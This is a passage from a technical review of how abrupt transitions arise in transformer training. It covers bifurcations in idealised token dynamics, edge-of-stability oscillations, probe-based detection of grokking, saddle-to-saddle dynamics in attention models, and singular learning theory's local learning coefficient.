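When $I_2$ is less than half of $I_1$, the fraction is positive. The clustered states then exist only above the threshold, and clustering sets in gradually as $\kappa$ rises. For $\beta$ above about 2.447, the fraction is negative and the curve bends back below the threshold. A clustered state then becomes the one that best balances attraction and disorder while the uniform state is still stable, so the favoured state changes discontinuously. *Phase transitions for the noisy transformer model in arbitrary dimension* (2026) extends this comparison from the circle to spheres of any dimension.

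So there is a proved bifurcation in an idealised transformer, and it is abrupt when attention is sharp. Its relevance to real models is limited, first because they have too few layers for the effect to build up. If one layer counts as one unit of time and $\kappa$ is 1 per cent above the threshold, the ripple grows by 1 per cent per layer and reaches 1.6 times its original size after 48 layers. At 1 per cent below the threshold, it shrinks to 0.6 times its original size. A forward pass would show a modest difference between the two cases, with no jump.

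An even more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the same rule is repeated indefinitely, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. An arrangement of tokens that one layer leaves unchanged will usually be altered by the next, so there is no fixed point that could gain or lose stability. This objection does not apply to looped models, which run the same block many times, but Farid lists as an open question whether they have periodic orbits that carry out computation.

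Farid also measured how strongly the tokens align in GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all pointing the same way). With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the particle model predicts. In the trained network, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Clustering over depth therefore describes the untrained network better than the trained one.

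Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, fitted the layer dynamics of real models directly. For each of 96 long documents, they reduced the token vectors at a layer to two numbers. The first compares the document's distance from the other documents with the scatter of its own tokens, and the second is the effective number of directions in which those tokens vary. A forward pass then becomes a path in a plane. They described the step from layer to layer by

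$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+F(x_t)+\text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ is the position in the plane (on logarithmic axes), $v_t$ is the previous step, and $F$ is a field of average pushes that is the same for all layers.

Song and colleagues linearised $F$ at a reference point, the typical position of trained models' states in later layers. In 156 networks with random weights, the linearisation had the form of a saddle, with paths diverging in one direction. In eight trained models, it had the form of a stable node, with paths converging. They then followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models jumped from almost zero to a large majority, and $\alpha$ dropped to about zero.

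This resembles the two-times method, with layers as the time and the training step as the control parameter. It is good evidence that the geometry of the representations changes abruptly early in training, but weaker evidence for a bifurcation. Using one field $F$ for all layers assumes that layers acting on the same state have similar effects, which is doubtful because their weights differ. The reference point also need not be a fixed point, since the fitted push there can be nonzero. The estimated convergence in trained models is only about 1.1 per cent per layer, so a deviation takes 63 layers to halve, and the deepest of the models has 48. The sign of the convergence rate distinguishes the two regimes, but in Pythia-1.4B the rate went from about zero to positive without a jump. Song and colleagues compare the event to the formation of induction heads, but only because both are abrupt.

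The convergence of two summary numbers is also weak evidence about the full vectors. Farid found that training a six-layer Pythia model made single layers stretch small disturbances much more, while the amount the whole stack stretched them increased only slightly and had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000.

### Generation time: a loop with frozen weights

Text generation feeds the model's output back into its input, a loop that a forward pass lacks. The sampling temperature, which sets how often the model departs from its most likely token, is a natural control parameter. At temperature zero, GPT-2 ended up repeating a phrase on 37 of Farid's 40 test prompts. Higher temperatures break these repetitions, but the temperature at which half of them break falls as the text gets longer, so it is not a fixed critical value.

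The weights do not change during generation. Training can alter the generation loops from one checkpoint to the next, but ordinary pretraining computes the loss on given text and never runs these loops. A bifurcation in generation could therefore accompany an abrupt transition in the pretraining loss but not cause it.

### Training time: the edge of stability

If the learning rate is constant and every step uses all the data, each training step applies the same rule to the weights, so the usual definition of a bifurcation fits exactly.

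Near a minimum, along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss is $\lambda q^2/2$, where $q$ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is $\lambda q$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$q_{t+1}=q_t-\eta\lambda q_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,q_t .$$

The distance shrinks if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which for positive curvature means $\lambda<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $q$ by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other as it approaches. At 21, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the first to reach the threshold.

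At the threshold the factor is −1, and the minimum loses stability in a period-doubling (or flip) bifurcation. The higher-order terms of the loss determine what happens next. Farid's example is the loss $(u^2-1)^2/4$, whose minimum at $u=1$ has curvature 2, so the threshold is $\eta=1$. At $\eta=1.05$ the weight alternates between about 0.87 and 1.09 instead of settling at 1. Larger learning rates produce cycles of four and then eight steps. From about $\eta=1.31$, Farid found no cycle of up to 64 steps.

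In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks trained on full batches typically move to this threshold by themselves. The sharpness rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss goes on falling with small ups and downs. They called this regime the edge of stability. A two-variable model by Damian and colleagues, which Farid uses, explains why training does not diverge. If $\lambda_t$ is the sharpness at step $t$ and $\delta_t=\eta\lambda_t-2$ measures how far it is above the threshold, then

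$$q_{t+1}=-(1+\delta_t)\,q_t,\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta^2\,(a-g^2q_t^2).$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which training sharpens the minimum, and $g$ measures how quickly the sharpness varies with the weights. Once $\delta_t$ is positive, the oscillation $q_t$ grows. When $q_t$ is large enough, the term $g^2q_t^2$ outweighs $a$ and brings the sharpness back down.

In this model the sharpness is part of the state, not a control parameter. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, separates two kinds of motion. A network with more weights than it needs has a continuous valley of minima. The weights oscillate across the valley, where the flip occurs, and drift along it towards lower sharpness. The position along the valley changes slowly and acts as the control parameter for the motion across it. Gan proves that gradient descent with a learning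 rate exactly at the threshold converges to the valley if it starts close enough, the higher-order terms limit the oscillation, and the sharpness varies along the valley. The proof assumes that every point of the valley has a single sharpest direction.

Farid tested how far this applies to a transformer with one block, two attention heads and vectors of length 32, trained to predict sequences from a fixed random process with twelve symbols. Farid trained it on full batches at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, and repeated the series with three seeds. In each series, 48 of the 56 runs trained successfully. Their final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times $2/\eta$, with a median of 1.07, and none settled at a fixed point. At learning rates below 0.05, the loss alternated almost perfectly between values above and below its slowly declining trend. At larger rates the fluctuations became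 irregular, and at still larger rates training diverged. In two of the series, successful and unsuccessful learning rates were interleaved near the upper limit.

A closer look at 26 of these runs showed that two to six eigenvalues were above the threshold at once, and the sharpest direction changed almost completely from one step to the next. The transformer therefore violates Gan's assumption of a single sharpest direction. Farid does not claim to have seen a full sequence of period doublings, because the slow drift of the loss hides any period longer than two.

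For larger models, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, simulated training on a quadratic approximation of the loss around a checkpoint. After correcting for directions of negative curvature, they tested whether a slightly higher learning rate would make the simulated run diverge while the real one stayed stable. It commonly did in language models of up to 787 million parameters, but not once the learning rate became small enough, for instance after the usual decay late in training, or when the batches were too small.

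Period doubling is a real bifurcation in transformer training, but it differs from learning a skill. It changes how the weights move from step to step, and in Farid's runs the resulting oscillation lasted until the end of training, whereas an abrupt transition is over quickly. Its threshold depends only on curvature and learning rate, whatever the network has learned.

A model with two weights, which Farid takes from earlier work on loss spikes, illustrates the difference. Its loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, so any pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. With $\eta=0.95$, the stability threshold for the curvature is 2.11. When gradient descent starts where the curvature is 2.74, it overshoots, the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01. Their product is 1, as it would have been with a small learning rate. The instability changed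 which of many equivalent solutions the run found, but not the function it learned.

Along a direction of negative curvature, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is greater than 1 at every learning rate, so the weights move away from the critical point however small the steps are. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. Moving past a saddle depends on this second kind of instability, which has no learning-rate threshold. The two kinds of instability may still interact. Farid cites work in which grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training set, coincided with loss spikes.

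### A probe that splits

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) uses a bifurcation to determine when concepts emerge during training. A probe models the network's hidden vectors $z$ as $K$ round clusters. It learns the clusters' centres and a shared precision $\tau$, the inverse of the assumed variance within each cluster. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network.

All centres start near the mean of the data. Whether they separate can be worked out for one dimension and two centres, placed at $\pm\varepsilon$ around a mean of zero. If the data have variance $\sigma^2$, the probe's average loss for small $\varepsilon$ is, up to a constant,

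$$\frac{\tau\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(1-\tau\sigma^2)+\frac{\tau^4\,\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{12}\,\varepsilon^4 .$$

If $\tau\sigma^2<1$, separating the centres raises the loss. If $\tau\sigma^2>1$, a small separation lowers it, and the fourth-order term stops the centres from moving apart indefinitely. In many dimensions the direction of greatest variance is the first to become unstable, at the critical precision

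$$\tau_c=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors. Near this point the separation follows the pitchfork equation $\dot\varepsilon=(\tau-\tau_c)\varepsilon-c\,\varepsilon^3$ with $c>0$, plus noise. The centres separate when the cluster width that the probe assumes becomes smaller than the spread of the data in their widest direction.

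For a fixed dataset, this threshold dates back to 1990 work on clustering. Yang extends it by letting $\tau_c$ change as the network learns and tracking the ratio $\tau/\tau_c$, which requires no labels. The pitchfork occurs in the probe. The network would train identically without the probe, and its covariance can grow smoothly through the critical value, so whether the crossing also marks an event in the network is an empirical question.

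Yang's most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Yang trained one with 2,048 entries on activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps. Yang scored how specialised each entry was by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most and computing the share belonging to the most common part of speech. Before about step 200, an entry's score was unrelated to its final score. The correlation between the two was 0.16 at step 261, which Yang takes as the onset of the bifurcation, 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The tenth of entries with the highest scores at step 1,000 had an average final score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 by chance.

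Early specialisation is thus a useful predictor, even within groups of entries that respond to tokens of similar frequency. But only the autoencoder changes here, while the language model is frozen. Yang explains that the autoencoder was needed because, in layer 6 of the trained model, the variance in the widest direction is about 380 times the average. A probe attached directly to the hidden vectors therefore starts above its critical precision and never visibly crosses it.

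In the grokking experiments, the transformer itself is learning. Yang trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, using 30 per cent of all possible sums. With a weight decay of 1.0 (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), the probe crossed its threshold at about step 37. The network had memorised the training set by about step 250, but answered most unseen sums correctly only from about step 8,900. Weight decay had a large effect on this last step and hardly any on the crossing:

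| Weight decay | Steps until the network generalised (three runs each) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 ± 900 |
| 0.7 | 17,000 ± 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 ± 6,000 |
| 0.3 | 38,000 ± 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 88,000 ± 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 147,000 ± 24,000 |
| 0 | not within 50,000 |

In Yang's interpretation, the crossing makes the old state unstable, and the network then stays near a saddle until weight decay drives it away. The waiting time scales roughly as the weight decay to the power −1.23. Yang presents this as an empirical fit for this task, not a prediction of the theory, and the pitchfork equation has no explicit weight decay term.

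The equation also does not explain the long wait very well. A pitchfork is slow just above its threshold, but by step 100 the probe's precision was already at least 20 times the critical value. The equation's variable $\varepsilon$ is the separation of the probe's centres, whereas Yang judges the end of the plateau by how tightly the network's hidden vectors group by correct answer. That grouping tightened by about four orders of magnitude within a few hundred steps, while test accuracy rose. The network did change abruptly, but thousands of steps after the probe's bifurcation.

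Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict, at step 100, whether and roughly when the network will generalise. In these experiments the ratio adds little to what could be predicted from the weight decay alone, because the crossing occurred within the first 60 steps in every run, including the three without weight decay that never generalised. Those three runs also ended with a higher ratio than any run that generalised.

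## Plateaus near saddle points in the training of attention

Gradient descent can produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop in the loss without a bifurcation. This can happen on a fixed loss surface if training starts close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction leads downhill. Most mathematical theories of how attention learns rely on this mechanism, called a saddle passage.

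### A model with two weights

The smallest example has two weights whose product should be 1:

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2 .$$

Farid's example of a loss spike uses the same loss, but here training starts near zero and takes very small steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

$$\dot a=b\,(1-ab),\qquad \dot b=a\,(1-ab).$$

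At $a=b=0$ both rates are zero. Nearby, the loss is about $\tfrac12-ab$, which falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle. Learning starts slowly because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so increasing $a$ barely changes $ab$ while $b$ is close to zero.

If both weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, they stay equal, and their product $s=ab$ obeys

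$$\dot s=2s(1-s),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+(\varepsilon^{-2}-1)\,e^{-2t}} .$$

The product reaches one half after a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 9.2 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 time units in both cases. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without changing the speed of the drop, so the drop takes up a smaller share of the run.

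No bifurcation occurs here, because the loss has no control parameter, the solutions with $ab=1$ exist from the start, and the curvature at the origin stays the same. The slow region is not a ghost either, because it surrounds an actual fixed point.

### When a bifurcation does occur

A small change to the loss introduces a bifurcation. The following is an illustration and does not describe any particular network:

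$$L=\tfrac12(c-p\,ab)^2+\tfrac m2(a^2+b^2).$$

Here $p$ is the strength of an earlier component whose output $a$ and $b$ use, $c$ is a positive target and $m$ is the weight decay. With $p$ frozen and $a=b=x$, gradient flow gives

$$\dot x=(pc-m)\,x-p^2x^3 ,$$

which is the pitchfork equation with $r=pc-m$. If $pc<m$, weight decay pulls the weights back faster than the error pushes them up, and the zero state is stable. At $pc=m$ it loses stability, and above that point there are two stable states, at $x=\pm\sqrt{pc-m}/p$. With $c=1$ and $m=0.1$, the later component cannot start to grow until the earlier one has reached a strength of 0.1. For $p=1$ and a single input and output, the equilibrium equations for a two-layer linear network in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) lead to the same threshold.

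Now suppose another part of the loss slowly raises $p$. The later component then goes through a bifurcation during a single training run, with $p$ as the control parameter. This description assumes that $p$ changes much more slowly than $a$ and $b$ settle. The assumption is plausible early in training, because the term $\tfrac12(c-p\,ab)^2$ changes $p$ at a rate of only $ab\,(c-p\,ab)$, which is close to zero while $a$ and $b$ are small. It fails close to the threshold, where $a$ and $b$ settle ever more slowly, and again once they are large enough to change $p$ appreciably. As with the weights of the Hopfield network, treating $p$ as part of the state removes the bifurcation.

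Even in this illustration, the loss drops later than the bifurcation. $x$ shrinks until $p$ reaches the threshold, so it is smallest at the bifurcation. If $p$ rises at a constant rate, $x$ then takes as long to return to its starting value as it spent shrinking, and only after that can it grow to a useful size. Gradient noise shortens the delay because it stops $x$ from shrinking indefinitely.

The threshold exists only because of weight decay. With $m=0$, the zero state is a saddle for every positive $p$, and a larger $p$ only speeds up the escape. One could distinguish the two cases by freezing the earlier component at successive checkpoints and measuring the lowest curvature of the loss at the later component's zero state. The plateau is a saddle passage if this curvature is negative throughout, but the later component has gone through a bifurcation if it changes from positive to negative.

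With more than two factors, the bifurcation is of a different type. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the strength of regularisation as the control parameter. In a linear network with three weight matrices, lowering this strength creates a non-zero solution in a saddle-node bifurcation, at a quarter of its unregularised size. The zero state remains stable however weak the regularisation is, so gradient flow that starts close enough to zero stays near it, and the weights need something else, such as noise, to reach the non-zero solution.

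The theories of attention discussed below leave out weight decay, so they contain no thresholds of this kind. But even arbitrarily small regularisation can fundamentally change the arrangement of critical points, as Taghvaei, Kim and Mehta (2017) found in *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks*. In the two-weight loss, any $m$ between 0 and 1 replaces the curve of minima $ab=1$ with just two minima, at $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-m}$.

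### Deep linear networks

The equation for $s$ goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but the network's training is nonlinear because its matrices multiply one another.

Their main model has two weight matrices and learns to map inputs to outputs under a squared loss. The correlations between inputs and outputs can be split into modes, each of which pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has a strength $s$. Saxe and colleagues assumed gradient flow, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights arranged so that the modes do not interact. If $u$ is the strength with which the network currently represents a mode, then

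$$\tau\dot u=2u(s-u),\qquad t_{1/2}\approx\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0},$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, $u_0$ is the starting value and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $u$ reaches half of $s$. Strong modes come first, and apart from the logarithm, a mode half as strong takes twice as long. If the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps. Between two steps the network is close to another saddle, where it represents the strong modes correctly and the rest hardly at all. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

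In simulations with 32 input patterns, the formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well even when the weights started from small random values, which let the modes interact. Networks with tanh hidden units behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this probably depends on the task.

A third weight matrix makes the plateau much longer. Each weight then grows in proportion to the product of two others, so if all start at $\varepsilon$, their common size $x$ obeys $\tau\dot x\approx s x^2$ while it is small. The plateau lasts about $\tau/(s\varepsilon)$, whereas with two matrices its length is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For $s=\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it lasts about 100 time units with three matrices and 4.6 with two. An attention head also multiplies three sets of weights, for keys, queries and values.

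### Linear attention

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to a single layer of attention. The model receives $N$ pairs $(x_n,y_n)$ with $y_n=w\cdot x_n$, followed by a query $x_q$, and must predict $w\cdot x_q$. Every sequence has its own random $w$, so the model can succeed only by inferring the relation from the examples in that sequence. The inputs are random $D$-dimensional vectors.

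"Linear" attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns matches between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. The output is still a nonlinear function of the input. With one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one value weight $v_i$ per head, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_n x_n .$$

Zhang and colleagues assumed small random initial weights and gradient flow on the squared error. They also initialized the weights that this task does not need at exactly zero, and proved that these weights stay at zero.

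Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights into one matrix, which leaves two factors per head. The loss then has a single plateau followed by a single drop. The plateau lasts about $\tau\ln(1/w_0)/\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert$, where $w_0$ is the starting size of the weights and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. After the drop, the model approximates ordinary least-squares regression on the examples in its context.

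Separate keys and queries, as in real transformers, give $2^D$ different functions at which training could come to rest. Each corresponds to learning some subset of the $D$ principal directions of the inputs, the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. From small weights, training visits only $D+1$ of them, taking the directions in order of decreasing variance $\lambda_j$. At each drop, one head aligns its key and query with the next direction, while the other heads hardly change. If we assume exact alignment, the value weight of that head follows

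$$\tau\dot v=\lambda_j^2v^2-\lambda_j^3\left(1+\frac{1+\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda/\lambda_j}{N}\right)v^5,\qquad t_{\text{plateau}}\approx\frac{\tau}{\lambda_j^2\,v_{\text{start}}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda$ is the total variance and $v_{\text{start}}$ is the value weight at the beginning of the plateau. From the same starting value, a direction with a quarter of the variance takes sixteen times as long.

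In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 examples per sequence. Their formula for the loss gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final value of 0.14, which the simulated curves matched well. The timing of the later drops varied more from seed to seed, because $v_{\text{start}}$ depends on the random starting weights and all the training since then. This may help explain why the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues followed acquired the same skill at different steps.

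Each attention head in a real transformer has many pairs of key and query vectors. With eight directions to learn, training showed eight clear plateaus when each head had one pair, four when it had two pairs, and two when it had four. All the pairs in a head share a value weight. Once the first pair has made the value weight grow, the other pairs have larger gradients and follow almost immediately. The value weight has a role like that of $p$ in the illustration above, but there is no threshold without weight decay. The earlier component speeds up the later one without changing the stability of its zero state.

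Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, used a similar model to explain why training on several related tasks can end the plateau sooner. They compared drawing $w$ from two groups of tasks that share some directions with drawing it evenly from all the directions. If each group spans eight directions and four of these are shared, each shared direction carries 1/8 of the variance of $w$, compared with 1/12 when the variance is spread evenly over all twelve. The model learns the shared directions first and the rest quickly afterwards, so the length of the plateau depends mainly on the shared directions. A GPT-2 model trained on such mixtures also left its plateau earlier than one trained on a single task, which suggests that the effect does not depend on linear attention.

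### Why heads grow one after another

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) ask why so many architectures learn in steps. They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. They prove that whenever a smaller network has a point with zero gradient, a network with more units has zero-gradient points that compute the same function, for instance with the extra units switched off. Under mild conditions, the best solution with one head is therefore a saddle point for a model with two heads.

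They also prove that training preserves some simple arrangements of the weights. For example, a head whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, so the model continues to behave as if it had one head fewer. If only one more head grows appreciably as training leaves a saddle, the weights stay close to such an arrangement and arrive near the best solution with that number of heads, where the loss levels off again. When this repeats, the solutions become more complex one head at a time.

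In linear attention, small differences between the starting weights are enough to make only one head grow. In a linear network with two weight matrices, the selection comes from the data, because strong modes grow exponentially faster than weak ones. The simplest equation that behaves like linear attention is $\dot v=v^2$, whose solution is $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second has reached only 0.038 when the first reaches 1, at $t=99$. Under exponential growth with equal rates, the first would still be only 25 per cent larger.

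The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly affects its plateaus, but adding heads to linear attention shortens them because it narrows the gaps between the largest starting weights. In a linear network, making all modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first, whereas the corresponding change in linear attention only shortens the plateaus.

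### Focus and dilution in softmax attention

Exact solutions are rarely available with softmax, so *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) approximates the training dynamics near one critical point at a time. The transformer it studies has one layer and one softmax head, with embedding, key, query and output matrices but no MLP, value matrix or normalisation. All weights start as random numbers of size $\varepsilon$.

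The training sequences come from a random process that repeats the current token with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draws a token from a fixed distribution. One token is more frequent than the rest, which are about equally common. The analysis assumes unlimited data and very long sequences.

Near a saddle, the distance from it along the unstable direction grows like $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the initial distance and $\mu$ is the steepness of the descent. The distance stays small for a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\mu$, during which a linear approximation is accurate. Chen and colleagues use this argument repeatedly to derive four stages of training.

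First, the embedding and output weights grow along a single direction set by the token frequencies. The key and query weights stay tiny because their gradient is zero to first order around the origin. Training then approaches a second saddle, where the model predicts each token according to its overall frequency, regardless of context.

At this second saddle, only the key and query weights have an unstable direction. They grow exponentially along it, and attention concentrates on the most frequent token, which is the "focus" of the title. The growth rate is proportional to $\rho$, which determines how strongly the next token depends on the current one, and to the fourth power of the size the embedding and output weights have reached. As with the value weights in linear attention, the weights already learned determine how quickly the next ones grow.

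In the third stage, dilution, the strengthening attention changes the gradients for the embeddings. The frequent token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings move in opposite directions, and the rare tokens attend less strongly to the frequent one. The embeddings still lie along a single line, so the model cannot yet distinguish the rare tokens from one another.

If the rare tokens are equally frequent, training can get stuck here, at a critical point with no unstable direction to first order. Chen and colleagues analyzed a vocabulary of three tokens in which the frequencies of the two rare ones differ from a shared value by $\pm\delta$. Under a mild condition, an unstable direction appears that leads off the line, with a growth rate proportional to $\delta$. The embeddings can then separate, and a new cycle of focus and dilution begins. Halving $\delta$ should roughly double the time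 training spends on the plateau.

Chen and colleagues call this last change a bifurcation of critical points. The term is appropriate, but the control parameter is $\delta$, a property of the data that is fixed during a run, much as sample size is in singular learning theory. The bifurcation is therefore a difference between datasets. Within a run, training leaves a saddle, and does so more slowly when $\delta$ is smaller.

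In an experiment with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention from all positions to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550, then fell from the other tokens. The cycle repeated for the second most frequent token and then the remaining ones. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on Wikipedia articles and on short children's stories. In the Wikipedia run, attention from the word "continue" was at first spread out, then concentrated on whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on the word itself.

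The proofs cover the neighbourhood of each critical point. The evidence that training moves from the first saddle to the second comes from simulations. Experiments on real text show that the pattern does not depend on the artificial data, but they use the same one-layer model and so provide no evidence about larger architectures.

### How close the models are to practice

Linear attention leaves out both softmax and MLPs. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends it as a proxy for transformers, arguing that it preserves several features of their training: the Adam optimiser outperforms plain stochastic gradient descent, gradient noise has heavy tails, and the loss surface is much steeper in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues put softmax back into their model and again saw one drop in the loss with merged keys and queries and several with separate ones, though between drops the loss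 sometimes kept falling slowly instead of flattening.

The small starting weights are a more serious limitation. As Zhang and colleagues raised the initial scale from 0.02 to 0.8 in linear attention with separate keys and queries, the plateaus shortened until the loss decayed exponentially. Practical initialisations often lie between these extremes, where the loss curves look like a mixture of the two. Zhang and colleagues compare this mixed shape with the loss curves that Olsson's group recorded as induction heads formed.

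Training can plateau even when the weights do not start close to zero. In the general theory of Zhang and colleagues, the weights have to start near an arrangement that uses fewer units than the task needs. Large weights that are random in every direction are almost never near such an arrangement. But a linear network with large starting weights of low rank had plateaus later in training, though not at the beginning. The theory fails for some common nonlinearities. For example, tanh networks need not approach the next saddle even from small weights.

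All of these theories describe gradient flow, in which a small gradient means slow movement. The Adam optimiser instead divides each gradient by its recent typical size. In the two-weight example without noise, this would make the weights grow at a nearly constant speed, and the long wait near the saddle would disappear. With small batches, noise can dominate the typical gradient, so weak signals may still produce slow learning, but the formulas for the length of the plateau no longer apply. Most of these theories also average over unlimited data, but in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the training of single-head linear attention exactly for a finite number of examples, and related the onset of memorisation and generalisation to the curvature of the loss surface.

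Only partial results exist for deep networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at the origin and proved that, along the best escape direction, a single mode dominates the weight matrices of the deeper layers, increasingly so with depth. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), whether training then continues from saddle to saddle until the end is an open problem, especially for deeper networks. The attention models above have a single layer, whereas an induction circuit in an ordinary transformer needs attention heads in two layers.

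## How singular learning theory predicts transitions

An attention head whose output matrix is zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so its key, query and value weights can change without affecting the loss. Solutions with an unused head, such as those that saddle-to-saddle training pauses near, therefore have more freedom in their weights than solutions that use every head. Singular learning theory measures this freedom, called degeneracy, and uses it to predict when a Bayesian learner switches from a simple solution to a more complex one.

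### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always produce different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The second condition means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the distribution at a non-zero rate. A model that violates either condition is singular.

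Neural networks violate both. If we double a head's query matrix and halve its key matrix, every product $q_i\cdot k_j$ stays the same, and so does the output. Such symmetries exist throughout parameter space. If they were the only degeneracy, we could account for it by counting fewer parameters. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician says the theory is interesting because the degeneracy varies from place to place. Qualitatively different solutions leave different amounts of freedom to change the parameters, and a Bayesian learner trades this freedom off against accuracy.

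### Degeneracy as a volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy by counting nearby parameters that are almost as good. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss, averaged over unlimited data. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

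$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity and $c$ is a constant. If $m=1$, making the tolerance ten times smaller divides the volume by $10^\lambda$. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the solution is more degenerate.

We can work out a few small cases directly, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1:

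| Excess loss | Volume below $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}\,(2+\log(1/\epsilon))$ | 1/2 | 2 |

In the last case the condition is $|ab|<\delta$, with $\delta=\sqrt\epsilon$. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every $b$ qualifies when $a<\delta$, and only $b<\delta/a$ qualifies when $a$ is larger. The area of the quarter is therefore $\delta+\int_\delta^1(\delta/a)\,da=\delta(1+\log(1/\delta))$, and multiplying by four gives the volume in the table. The low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, and the logarithm comes from where its arms meet. At $\epsilon=0.0001$ the cross has an area of 0.22, about 700 times that of the disc for $a^2+b^2$.

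The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ from the theory of saddle passages has $\lambda=1/2$ at each of its minima, because near a minimum only the combination $1-ab$ affects the loss.

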